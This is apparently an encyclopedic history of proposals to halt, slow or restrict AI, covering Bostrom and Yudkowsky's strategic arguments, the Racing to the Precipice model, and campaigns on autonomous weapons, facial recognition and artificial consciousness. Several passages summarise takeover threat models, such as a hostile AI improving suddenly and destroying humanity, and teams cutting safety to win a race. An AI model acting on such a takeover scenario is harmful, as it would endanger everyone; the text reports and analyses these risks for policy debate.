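Kurzweil had told Joy that nobody could stop a broad field without a totalitarian state. Bostrom later stated the belief in inevitability more carefully in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). His technological completion conjecture holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

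The conjecture doesn't specify when a capability will arrive, who will have it first or what will come before it, so Bostrom could believe it and still think that the order of inventions was worth trying to influence.

The "if" clause assumes that development continues, so the conjecture cannot show that stopping all development is impossible. It is a stronger argument against a ban on AI alone, because the rest of science would carry on and the condition would still hold. The conjecture then implies that AI would eventually be developed, but this could take several centuries. It is therefore compatible with a moratorium that lasts until researchers know how to build AI safely.

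Bostrom was not entirely convinced that progress must continue, either. In the 2002 paper he had written that economic and technological progress "may not be as inevitable as it appears to us", because in many places it had stood still or gone backward for long periods.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom pointed out that people apply the inevitability argument inconsistently. When a government proposes to cut funding for a risky field, researchers object that others will do the work anyway, but nobody calls a proposed increase wasteful for the same reason. If extra funding can bring a discovery forward, cutting funding can delay it. By then Bostrom also thought that slower progress in computer hardware would probably be better for humanity's long-term future, because people would have more time to learn how to control a superintelligence. This was a considerable change from his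 position in 2002, though he was still far from proposing a halt.

### How much delay a little safety is worth

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) begins by arguing that a civilization spread through the local supercluster of galaxies could support an enormous number of people. Even on its most conservative estimate, which counts only biological humans living around ordinary stars, every second of delay in settling it loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives. A utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible, would therefore seem obliged to speed up technology before doing almost anything else.

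Bostrom drew the opposite lesson, and the arithmetic is simple. Suppose that a successful future would last *T* years and be equally valuable in each of them, and that the chance of reaching it is *p*. Its expected value is *p* × *T*. A delay of *D* years costs *p* × *D*, while raising the chance of success by one percentage point gains 0.01 × *T*. The extra safety is therefore worth the delay as long as

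*D* < 0.01 × *T* / *p*.

Galaxies last for billions of years. If *T* is one billion years and success is nearly certain, the limit on how long a delay is worth accepting for one more percentage point of success is 10 million years. If the chance of success is only 50 percent, the limit rises to 20 million, because there is less to lose by waiting. Bostrom wrote that one percentage point would be worth a delay of "over 10 million years."

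The same formula applies to the delays that people actually propose. A ten-year halt loses at most ten years out of a billion, so it is worthwhile if it lowers existential risk by more than one chance in 100 million. This is a very strong argument for delay if delay makes the future safer, but a halt would be a mistake if it raised the risk by the same amount, perhaps by handing the lead to someone careless. The lost time is so small that the decision depends almost entirely on how a halt would affect the risk. Bostrom and his colleagues doubted that a halt would be safer, but the arithmetic doesn't support that doubt.

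Bostrom thought speed should matter much more to someone who cares only about people who are alive now or who will exist anyway. On this "person-affecting" view, nobody suffers a loss by never being born, but a delay may deprive existing people of their only chance at a much longer life. He thought someone with this view should balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

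In 2002 he estimated that 150,000 people died each day, or about 55 million a year, out of some six billion. If advanced technology could have prevented all of those deaths, each year of delay would allow the deaths of 0.9 percent of the population. A ten-year halt would then have to reduce the risk of extinction by about nine percentage points to offset those deaths. Max More's objection to Joy, that billions would go on falling ill and dying during a halt, is therefore serious on this view but nearly irrelevant on the utilitarian one.

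### Strategies for everyone, for a majority and for one group

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, classified strategies for reducing risk according to how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even one person or small group refuses. A majoritarian strategy needs most of a large body, such as a legislature, a country's voters or the members of the United Nations. A local strategy needs only enough talent, determination and money in one place to do a particular task.

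He considered unanimous strategies unworkable and complained that people kept proposing them anyway. He thought majoritarian strategies sometimes succeeded, but only after decades and with a lot of luck, and that their odds looked better than they were because history books focused on the movements that had won. He usually found local strategies the most plausible. He observed that raising $100 million is hard, but much easier than changing global politics.

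Yudkowsky then applied this scheme to technology, arguing that one group can speed up a desirable technology, while slowing a dangerous one takes a majority and halting it tends to require everyone. He therefore advised people to ask which technologies they could realistically hurry or delay, and in what order they wanted them, instead of asking whether to develop a technology. His position was close to Bostrom's, but he also explained why a halt was the hardest choice.

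Whether a halt to AI needs everyone's cooperation depends on how much damage one defector can do. Yudkowsky thought a majority would be enough if the first AI could not cause a global catastrophe by itself and a large number of friendly AIs could protect people from a few hostile ones. Governments could then require researchers to publish their safety plans and punish those whose systems did harm, and it wouldn't matter much if some people broke the rules.

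He doubted both conditions because he expected AI to improve suddenly. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. The reaction died out as long as each splitting atom caused, on average, slightly less than one more to split, but grew by itself once that average rose just above one. Similarly, an AI would stall if each self-improvement led to 0.9994 further improvements, but might race ahead if it led to 1.0006. The first AI past that threshold could destroy humanity before anyone responded if it was hostile, or might be able to prevent anyone from building a hostile one if it was friendly.

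On these assumptions a single careful team could save everyone, so Yudkowsky put his effort into that approach. He expected it to be hard because the team would have to succeed on its first attempt and before anyone less careful finished. He admitted he could not calculate the chance of a sudden jump in AI capability. But he argued that a design safe enough for a sudden jump would probably also be safe under gradual progress, while one meant for gradual progress might fail completely in a jump.

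Yudkowsky also rejected waiting because he thought people of ordinary wisdom would not survive a million years of dangers like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when humanity came close to nuclear war. He expected that they would sooner or later need help from minds smarter than their own. Some people hoped to improve human intelligence first and let the improved humans build AI. Yudkowsky said he would be pleasantly surprised if that happened, but he would keep working on friendly AI in the meantime, because waiting could be fatal if AI turned out to be easier than improving human intelligence.

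Yudkowsky's preference for local action depends heavily on a sudden jump in AI ability, which not everyone expected. In a conversation with Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, published by GiveWell (2011), the charity evaluator's co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued that teams of humans and computers would probably surpass human ability in each field before computers did so alone. Those fields included the study of intelligence itself, so new tools might make the Singularity Institute's early work irrelevant. If Karnofsky was right, no single machine would decide the outcome at once, and by Yudkowsky's own reasoning, laws and treaties would become more useful.

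If the first friendly AI is to prevent anyone from building a hostile one, the local strategy ends in something much like a ban, enforced by whoever built that AI. Other groups may not trust its builders with so much power and may try to build such an AI first, so a plan that works for one team could produce a race when several adopt it. Yudkowsky eventually lost faith in the plan and called for a worldwide shutdown in 2023.

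### Computers anyone could buy

Much of this rested on a belief that AI would not need special equipment. Yudkowsky thought the missing ingredient was knowledge, not a large computer as many people assumed, and that better hardware reduced how much a builder needed to know. His extreme example was evolution, which had produced human intelligence with no understanding at all, through an immense amount of trial and error. He joked that, under a "mad science" version of Moore's law, the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world fell by one point every 18 months.

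Yudkowsky considered the growth of computing power a danger because it made AI easier to build without making it friendly. He could imagine rules that would effectively control the few very expensive supercomputers of the time, but he did not trust them to prevent AI, because laptops would eventually be as powerful. Unlike plutonium and enriched uranium, computers were already everywhere, even in phones, watches and dishwashers. He compared the situation to one in which cars and ships had been running on lumps of enriched uranium before anyone thought of the chain reaction.

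He declined to campaign for limits on supercomputers because the benefit was uncertain and the entire AI field would fight desperately against them. But he said he would put little effort into opposing such limits either, because he did not expect researchers working on friendly AI to need supercomputers.

This argument is stronger against a permanent ban than against a slowdown. If cheaper computing lowers the skill required to build a dangerous AI, limits on computing would delay that decline, even if not forever. Yudkowsky had classed slowing a technology as difficult rather than impossible, and he had other reasons to want more time. In 2006 most AI researchers did not regard safety as part of their problem, and he thought that anyone hoping to make progress on it would need probably about ten years of full-time study before the need became urgent. He predicted that a sudden grant of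 $10 million would mainly lead thousands of scientists to rewrite their applications to mention friendly AI.

### A model of the race

If several teams try to build the first powerful AI, each may neglect safety in order to win. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman analyzed this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), one of the first mathematical models of an AI race.

Each team in the model has a capability *c*, set at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* stands for enmity. A team does not care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers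 a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.4 and 1.0, know everything about each other, and consider losing to the other as bad as a disaster. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the higher score wins. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, it scores 0.8, and the rival can win by setting its own safety just under 0.2. The rival will do this because it prefers a small chance of winning safely to none. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.4, which raises its score to 1.0. The rival could match that only by taking no precautions at all. The leader then wins, with a 60 percent chance of disaster. The leader's safety level is set by the gap in capability, so the risk is greatest when the teams are close.

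Lower enmity lets the leader be much safer. With enmity (*e*) at 0.5, the leader could raise its safety to 0.8 before the rival would rather compete than let it win.

The more surprising result concerns information. Suppose that capabilities range from 0 to 2, with two teams and full enmity as before. Each team might know nothing about either team's capability, only its own, or both. Solving the model for the choices from which neither team would want to depart alone gives these averages:

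| What each team knows | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither capability | 1 for both teams | 0 |
| Its own capability | Half its own capability | 33 percent |
| Both capabilities | For the leader, the gap between the teams, up to 1 | 42 percent |

A team that doesn't know how close the race is has little reason to cut safety. If both teams begin at full safety, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety to 0.9 raises its chance of winning to about 55 percent, but has only a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster if it wins, so its chance of winning safely falls slightly below 50 percent. Once the teams can see that they are close, each has a strong reason to cut safety a little, because a small cut may decide the race.

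The size of the effect depends on how much skill matters. If capabilities range only from 0 to 1, neglecting safety matters more, and the three risks become 50, 67 and 67 percent. Once each team knows its own capability, learning its rival's does not raise the average risk any further. Armstrong and colleagues also found that adding more teams can increase the danger.

These results weaken the case that openness alone will make AI safer. Inspectors could make the race worse if they revealed how close two rivals were without also limiting what the rivals did. But the information in the model is about capability, whereas verifying a halt mainly lets each side learn whether the other has stopped. The model cannot show whether a halt would work, because its teams can choose only how carefully to build AI, not whether to build it.

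### What the first large survey recommended

By the early 2010s, researchers had made enough proposals to compare. The strategy series *AI Risk and Opportunity* listed options including greater awareness of safety, a team to build friendly AI, differential technological development and ways to confine an AI. Kaj Sotala, a researcher connected with the Singularity Institute, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy published a much fuller review, *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2014). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can handle the full range of human intellectual tasks. Sotala and Yampolskiy divided the proposals into actions by society, external constraints on an AI and internal designs that would make it safe.

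Sotala and Yampolskiy did not consider relinquishment viable. They thought it had the same problems as regulation, but worse. They knew of no case in which people had permanently given up a technology with so many uses, and they saw no theoretical reason to expect relinquishment to work better in the future.

The lack of a precedent is evidence against a permanent ban, although few general-purpose technologies have given people comparable reasons for fear. It is weaker evidence against a moratorium.

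In "Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk: A Survey", Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy were more favorable to regulation than to relinquishment. They considered review boards for research, public money for safe AGI, differential technological development and worldwide surveillance. They saw serious problems with these proposals, including political resistance to mass surveillance. But governments had managed to regulate many technologies internationally, and an AGI arms race seemed to them one of the worst possible outcomes. They therefore supported regulation in general, without knowing which kind would work best. Unlike Kurzweil and McGinnis, they did not treat the difficulty of international control as a reason not to attempt it.

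### Those who expected a ban or a war

Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who worked on artificial brains, thought that millions of people would eventually demand a ban. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicted that the question of whether to build "artilects", machines vastly more intelligent than humans, would dominate twenty-first-century politics. "Cosmists" would regard building them as humanity's destiny, while "Terrans" would consider the risk of human extinction unacceptable and be prepared to kill the Cosmists to prevent it. He expected a war between the two groups, fought with late twenty-first-century weapons, to kill billions of people.

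De Garis leaned toward the Cosmists and continued his work, so he was hardly campaigning for relinquishment. He and Yudkowsky, who hoped to make AI friendly, both contributed to *How Do We More Greatly Ensure Responsible AGI?* (2006), which came out of a workshop in Washington. De Garis's forecast was largely speculation, but it covered how many people would want a ban on AI and how far they would go to get it. The others seldom considered this and asked instead whether governments could enforce a ban on people who wanted AI.

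Bostrom also considered using force to restrict a dangerous technology. In a 2002 paper, he imagined that a laboratory had just developed advanced nanotechnology, that others would soon follow, and that dangerous replicators were much easier to build than defenses. In this scenario, most countries would accept temporary limits on its use and thorough monitoring. If the others could not be persuaded, he argued, a powerful country or coalition should enforce the moratorium by threatening or using force, even against a state that had attacked nobody. He proposed this even though he called watertight bans exceedingly difficult in the same paper. He applied the proposal to nanotechnology but not to superintelligence, which he then hoped to see early.

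Anthony Berglas, an Australian software engineer, did want to hold back AI itself. In *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren* (2009), he proposed limiting the production of ever more powerful computers to deprive any future AI of processing power. He considered this urgent because existing computers were already almost powerful enough for AI. Yudkowsky had rejected controls on supercomputers partly because computers were everywhere, but Berglas's limit would have applied to the makers of new processors, who were far fewer than the owners of existing ones.

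## Campaigns to ban particular kinds of AI, from 2009

Berglas wanted to hold back AI as a whole, but other campaigners were by then asking governments to ban particular kinds, an idea similar to Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment. Between 2009 and 2021, they proposed bans on weapons that choose their own targets, facial recognition in public places, and research that might create machines able to suffer. Only the campaign against facial recognition has produced binding law.

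### Autonomous weapons

In September 2009, four academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) in Sheffield, England. Altmann, Asaro and colleagues (2013) later explained that robots able to select and attack targets by themselves had appeared in US military plans since the early 2000s, but governments had not discussed them internationally. In ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009), the founders asked only for an international discussion, but they wanted it to consider banning the development, deployment and use of these weapons.

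ICRAC's workshop in Berlin the next year showed how hard it would be to define the ban. Most participants agreed that machines should never decide to use force. They allowed possible exceptions where armed forces had long relied on automation, or where only automation could protect people from an immediate threat. Without exceptions, a ban might have covered the guns that ships use to shoot down incoming missiles. The participants also expected armies to object that robots under human control would lose to faster ones, and answered that they would welcome less effective robots if the rule bound everyone.

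The Register (2010) mocked the Berlin meeting and wrote that nobody serious had paid any attention to the roboticist Noel Sharkey, one of ICRAC's founders. In 2013 Human Rights Watch and other organizations started the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In May 2014 governments began talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Sharkey (2014) declared the first part of the founders' task complete in *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission*. Two months later, Sauer (2014) announced in *ICRAC’s new mission statement* that the group now wanted a binding treaty against developing, testing, producing or using autonomous weapons in any circumstances.

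AI researchers joined the campaign in July 2015 with an open letter, published by the Future of Life Institute, that called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". Stop Killer Robots (2015) reported 20,171 signatures, including 2,981 from AI and robotics researchers. The signatories included Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, which was trying to build general AI. The ban would not have affected most of the researchers' own work, so signing the letter was much easier than supporting a halt to AI development.

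The signatories argued that autonomous weapons would need no rare or costly materials, so every major military could mass-produce them and they would soon reach terrorists through the black market. McGinnis had used almost the same fact to argue that a ban on AI would fail. The weapons' low cost makes a ban more valuable but harder to enforce. A treaty might still help if it stopped large armies from mass-producing the weapons, since terrorists would then have fewer to buy. Supporters of the letter also pointed out in The Conversation's *Open letter* (2015) that armed forces could keep using defensive technologies.

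Some opponents thought a ban would lead to more deaths. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that machines might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers because they feel neither fear nor anger. He favored a moratorium until they could meet that standard. Governments also disagreed about what counted as an autonomous weapon. In 2018 China said it supported a ban on using such weapons, but its definition covered only systems that evolved by themselves and that nobody could switch off, which few armies would want.

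The convention's decisions require consensus, so one country can block them. Human Rights Watch, in *Killer Robots* (2024), blamed India, Israel, Russia and the United States in particular for using this rule to prevent progress. Supporters of a treaty therefore also turned to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto but resolutions are not binding. Human Rights Watch reported that 152 countries voted for the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023. The United States voted for that resolution and for another in 2024. But in December 2025 it joined Russia, Israel and three other states in opposing a third, which passed with 164 votes, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

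In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross asked governments to agree on rules on autonomous weapons by 2026. They repeated the appeal in August 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026). By then the convention's experts had spent more than two years drafting possible elements of an agreement. In September nearly 130 countries accepted a text defining the weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70 countries that considered the experts' work a basis for negotiations.

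The decision fell to the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covered the weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

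Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described how delegates weakened the proposal on the last night. His organization, Lex International, campaigns for binding rules. At about 2:00 a.m., delegates considered a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 the delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and removed any mention of prohibitions.

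The final decision gives the experts until the end of 2028 to produce a text, and governments will decide only afterward whether it should be binding. Any country can still block it. Activists say armed drones have already struck targets independently in a few conflicts, though armies have not deployed them widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Campaigners could seek a treaty outside the convention, as opponents of land mines did in the 1990s. Such a treaty might make the weapons less acceptable but would not bind the United States or Russia unless they joined.

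### Facial recognition

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first large US city to ban its police and other agencies from using facial recognition, software that identifies people from images of their faces. Supporters of the ban feared that the software would let the police track anyone in public, and they also cited evidence of bias. In *Gender Shades* (2018), the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had tested three commercial systems that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Error rates reached 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men.

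More than a dozen other cities followed, including Oakland and Boston. Portland, Oregon, went further in 2020 and also banned private businesses from using the technology in places open to the public. Police organizations and the security industry opposed these laws, arguing that facial recognition helped solve serious crimes and that rules on its use would be enough. Some places later relaxed their bans. New Orleans banned the technology in 2020 but allowed police to use it to investigate violent crimes two years later.

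Even this fairly clear target was hard to define. San Francisco's ban covered possession as well as use, so the city's own iPhones, which unlock by recognizing a face, violated it. The city had to amend the law within months. In 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that police in San Francisco and Austin had got around their cities' bans by asking officers elsewhere to run searches for them. This was easy to do but difficult to hide, because reporters could find it in police records.

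In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large companies restricted their sales of facial recognition. IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its software, which it later extended indefinitely, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police until Congress passed a law governing it. These decisions showed that large companies would give up some revenue without waiting for their rivals. But specialized firms such as Clearview AI kept selling to the police, so the decisions did more to change who supplied the technology than to limit police access to it.

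The European Union's AI Act, whose prohibitions have applied since February 2025, forbids building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. It also prohibits police, with some exceptions, from identifying people in public in real time by their faces or other physical traits. The European Parliament had voted for a complete ban on real-time identification in 2023, but national governments insisted on keeping it for some police work. Police may use it to find certain victims and missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locate suspects in certain serious crimes. They normally need permission from a judge or an independent authority first.

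The Act does not apply to military or national security uses, and it has looser rules for searches of stored images than for live searches. In 2025 Hungary passed a law that let police use facial recognition to identify people at banned Pride marches, and critics argued that the law broke the Act. Part of the dispute was whether a search made shortly after someone filmed a march still counted as "real-time".

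### Machines that might suffer

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger asked for something closer to Joy's idea of relinquishing knowledge. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), he proposed a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on research that directly aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He used "consciousness" to mean having any experiences at all, so that being the system would feel like something.

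Evolution produced animals that could suffer, and Metzinger regarded the enormous amount of suffering that followed as a catastrophe. He thought engineers might cause a second one, because they could copy a conscious machine any number of times. Nobody can calculate the risk, because scientists have no accepted theory of consciousness and no theory of suffering that covers both animals and machines. Metzinger argued that it is wrong to take an incalculable risk of that size, so researchers should stop until they know more.

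Metzinger did offer a partial account of suffering, with four conditions that he thought a system must meet. It must be conscious, have a model of itself as a single self, experience some of its states as bad, and be unable to recognize its self-model as a model. Without the last condition, it would not experience the bad states as its own. If he is right, engineers can avoid creating suffering by making sure that a system lacks any one of these features, but nobody knows how to detect them in a machine.

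The phrase "knowingly risks" is the weakest part of the proposal. If nobody understands consciousness, almost any large AI project might risk creating it, and the moratorium could halt much of AI development. But a company that sincerely believes machines cannot be conscious would not be knowingly risking it, so it could carry on as before. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues checked existing systems against several scientific theories of consciousness. They found no strong candidates, but also no obvious technical obstacle to building systems with the features these theories emphasize. Ordinary work on more capable AI might therefore create consciousness unintentionally.

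Another objection is that building artificial systems may be one of the best ways to test theories of consciousness, in which case a moratorium would delay the understanding that could justify ending it. Metzinger could reply that scientists can still study humans and animals. Critics can also object that conscious machines might have good lives, though on the person-affecting view this is no reason to create them. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive. If so, the moratorium would prevent little suffering, though a narrow version would also do little harm.

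No country has adopted Metzinger's moratorium, though about seven in ten Americans favored a ban on sentient AI in a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research organization. Specialists have mostly preferred setting conditions to a ban. In *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025), Butlin and Theodoros Lappas recommended that organizations develop conscious systems only if this would help people understand AI consciousness, and only gradually, with safeguards against suffering.

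### Why one ban succeeded and the others stalled

| Target of the ban | Definition | Detecting violations | Military value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Governments dispute how much human control is enough | Hard, since a software change can remove the human | High |
| Facial recognition | Mostly clear, with disputes about exceptions | Possible through records, courts and journalists | Some, but the bans leave armed forces alone |
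| Artificial consciousness | No agreed theory or test | Impossible at present, even with full access to a system | None known |

A city that bans facial recognition gives its residents more privacy even if other cities don't ban it, and the council that passes the ban also controls the police who must obey it. By contrast, a state that gives up autonomous weapons may be weaker against one that keeps them, and it can't easily check whether its rivals have given them up too, because a drone that waits for human approval may look identical to one that doesn't. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, who both endorsed the Berlin statement, suggested in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013) that armed forces keep tamper-proof records of each attack, which inspectors could later examine for evidence of human control. These records might help inspectors investigate a suspicious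 attack, but they wouldn't reveal weapons that a state was saving for a war.

Metzinger's moratorium has made the least progress, though machine suffering has no known military use, so military value cannot be the only obstacle to a ban. The obstacle here is the lack of a test for consciousness, without which a government could not write an enforceable rule. A general halt would face a similar difficulty if it aimed to stop "dangerous" AI rather than training runs above a compute threshold.

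The facial recognition laws are weak evidence against Kurzweil's claim that only a totalitarian state could enforce a broad prohibition, because they restrict only how the software is used. Companies kept improving it, and anyone outside the bans could buy it. A general halt would have to stop development itself, in rival countries as well as at home, and none of these campaigns has achieved that.

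The failure in Geneva is also weak evidence about whether a general halt is possible. The talks failed in large part because any one of 128 countries can block agreement, whereas a halt to the most advanced AI might need only a few states to agree at first. Frontier AI probably has even more military value than autonomous drones, which makes agreement harder. But Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma depends on builders fearing for their own safety, and autonomous weapons don't create that fear because they mainly endanger the enemy.

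## Why AI safety researchers rarely argued for a slowdown, 2015–2022

Between 2015 and 2022, AI safety grew from a handful of people into a profession with its own funders, conferences and teams inside the leading companies, but hardly anyone in it publicly proposed slowing AI down. The Future of Life Institute published a letter against autonomous weapons in 2015 but did not ask anyone to stop building general AI until 2023. When some people in the field did propose a slowdown in 2022, they disagreed about whether their colleagues had considered the idea and rejected it or had avoided it.

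### Two conferences and three companies

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought academics, AI developers and Elon Musk together in Puerto Rico. The meeting produced an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and Musk gave $10 million to fund some of it. Two years later the institute held a second conference at Asilomar, California, where biologists had agreed in 1975 to restrict some genetic experiments. The AI researchers produced 23 principles, including that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety and that AI that improves itself should be subject to strict controls. None of the principles called for a halt, so a company could endorse all of them and continue its work unchanged.

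Some of the people most worried about AI went on to build it. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog many safety researchers read, told this history in *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, part of his 2022 Astral Codex Ten post "Why Not Slow AI Progress?". Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence. Another co-founder, Demis Hassabis, had talked of pausing development as AI neared superintelligence so that the world's best mathematicians could analyze the systems. Alexander guessed that DeepMind had hoped to gather the talent in one careful team with no rivals to rush it. OpenAI, which Musk, Sam Altman and others founded in December 2015, also presented itself as a safety project, but Alexander thought it had probably started the race DeepMind wanted to avoid. In 2021 several OpenAI safety researchers left to found Anthropic, which they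 described as even more careful.

OpenAI's charter of April 2018 came closest to promising restraint. It committed OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI first. The charter suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. This commitment could end a race between two companies, but it would not slow AI down, since the leader would gain OpenAI's staff and computers. OpenAI would also decide which rivals qualified.

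### Friends, funders and employers

Alexander thought AI was much like a world in which Exxon and Greenpeace both belonged to a "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties. Two of the biggest safety teams worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest developers of advanced AI. By his account, most of the $580 million that Anthropic raised in 2022 came from effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, and rationalists, the community around Yudkowsky's forum LessWrong.

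Personal ties were close too. When Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety, granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that its head, Holden Karnofsky, shared a house with two OpenAI researchers and was engaged to the sister of one of them, Dario Amodei. Amodei later became Anthropic's chief executive.

These ties made a slowdown awkward to propose, because the proposer would often be asking friends to give up their work, but they do not prove that anyone kept quiet for the sake of a salary or a friend. Grace listed this discomfort among the less flattering motives she had noticed, along with fascination with building a mind and the hope that AI would arrive in time to save her own generation from death. Jeffrey Heninger added a philosophical reason in a reply to Alexander, AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*. He argued that safety researchers and AI developers both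 wanted a technological utopia and thought AI the best tool for reaching it, which made them much closer to each other than environmentalists are to oil companies.

### The reasons people gave

The safety researcher Steven Byrnes, whom Grace quoted, thought regulation would fail because voters, politicians and businesses all like research that creates jobs and cures diseases. He also expected the attempt to do harm by making AI researchers see safety advocates as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites". Alexander feared the same reaction. New safety researchers would have to come mostly from AI students and academics, who generally like AI research.

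Advocates also risked losing influence with the AI companies. The companies paid for safety teams and gave them access to the newest models, and Alexander knew of one group that was trying to get all the companies to adopt a common policy on publishing dangerous results. Friendly companies might also help write regulation if it became necessary, and he saw little to gain by turning against them.

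Alexander worried more about who would take the lead. A campaign to shame AI companies would most damage those capable of shame, which in 2022 meant DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies that cared less about safety, such as Facebook, would then overtake them. He asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. The argument depends heavily on these dates, which he admitted he had made up. If the real choice were between 2030 and 2060, he wrote, alignment research might advance so far in the extra 30 years that even skeptics would pay attention.

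A political campaign would also need allies. Alexander imagined a coalition of trade unions, civil libertarians, conservatives hostile to technology and people worried about biased algorithms, none of whom had superintelligence as their main concern. Grace had heard people object that a frightened public would demand useless rules and lose sight of the real danger.

Others thought governments would not act even on a clear threat. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, pointed to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Governments had not banned it even after the Covid-19 pandemic, so he asked why anyone expected them to ban dangerous AI. In the discussion of Grace's essay, someone replied that the United States had just cut China off from the best AI chips, a costly step unlike anything governments had done in virology. That step showed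 that Washington took AI seriously, though as a technology to compete for rather than as a danger.

### The break in 2022

On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that his organization, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had a new strategy of "Death with Dignity". He no longer expected anyone to solve alignment in time, and proposed that people work to raise humanity's small chance of survival without expecting to succeed. He did not propose a slowdown, and wrote that even if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's researchers would destroy the world perhaps a year later. In June he added that once one developer could destroy the world, five more would be able to within two years.

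Some of his readers shared his pessimism and concluded that they should try something else. Within days, *The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)* suggested that the institute could have kept working on alignment while telling everyone else to find another approach. A LessWrong user called lc proposed one based on Israel's policy toward Iran's nuclear program. Israel builds missile defenses, but it also tries to delay an Iranian bomb, and it counts every year of delay as a gain even if Iran eventually gets one. By that logic, people who expected AGI to kill everyone should have been trying to peacefully persuade DeepMind's researchers to stop. The same user had tried this with EleutherAI, which released large language models openly, and after about an hour of argument some members conceded that they should not have published one of their technical findings.

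The post called the subject "quasi-taboo", and people who had been around for years disagreed in the replies. One had discussed a campaign against AGI research with colleagues on and off for five years. This person had long argued against it, believing that advocates should win over the industry's own experts before calling for bans, but had since changed sides, partly because AGI now seemed likely around 2030 instead of 2040. Another felt inhibited even thinking about the idea and suspected a "social flinch". The user lc then withdrew the word "taboo" but still reported a lot of odd resistance to raising the subject.

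A similar dispute broke out again in December. Andrew Critch, who had left Yudkowsky's institute in 2017, said it had felt fraught on LessWrong even to suggest that outsiders might understand the danger and be worth coordinating with. Another participant called this unfair, saying the whole field of AI governance rested on that idea. The following year, in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Leahy and Alfour made the harsher charge that people who privately wanted AGI development to stop were asking for less in public and calling it strategy.

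The evidence suggests a private judgment against arguing for a slowdown more than a strict taboo on the subject. Researchers discussed their reasons with each other but seldom published them, so few outsiders could test them. In *Slowing down AI progress?*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone asked what the community's consensus was, having found only one recent blog post on the subject. In a note added a year later to *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy*, also from 2022, the writer recalled that most people had thought a slowdown impossible or undesirable, for some good reasons and many that "in hindsight looked pretty dumb".

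### Grace's case for thinking about it

Grace published her essay on December 22, 2022, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. She tentatively favored trying to slow AI, but her main claim was that people had dismissed the idea without thinking it through.

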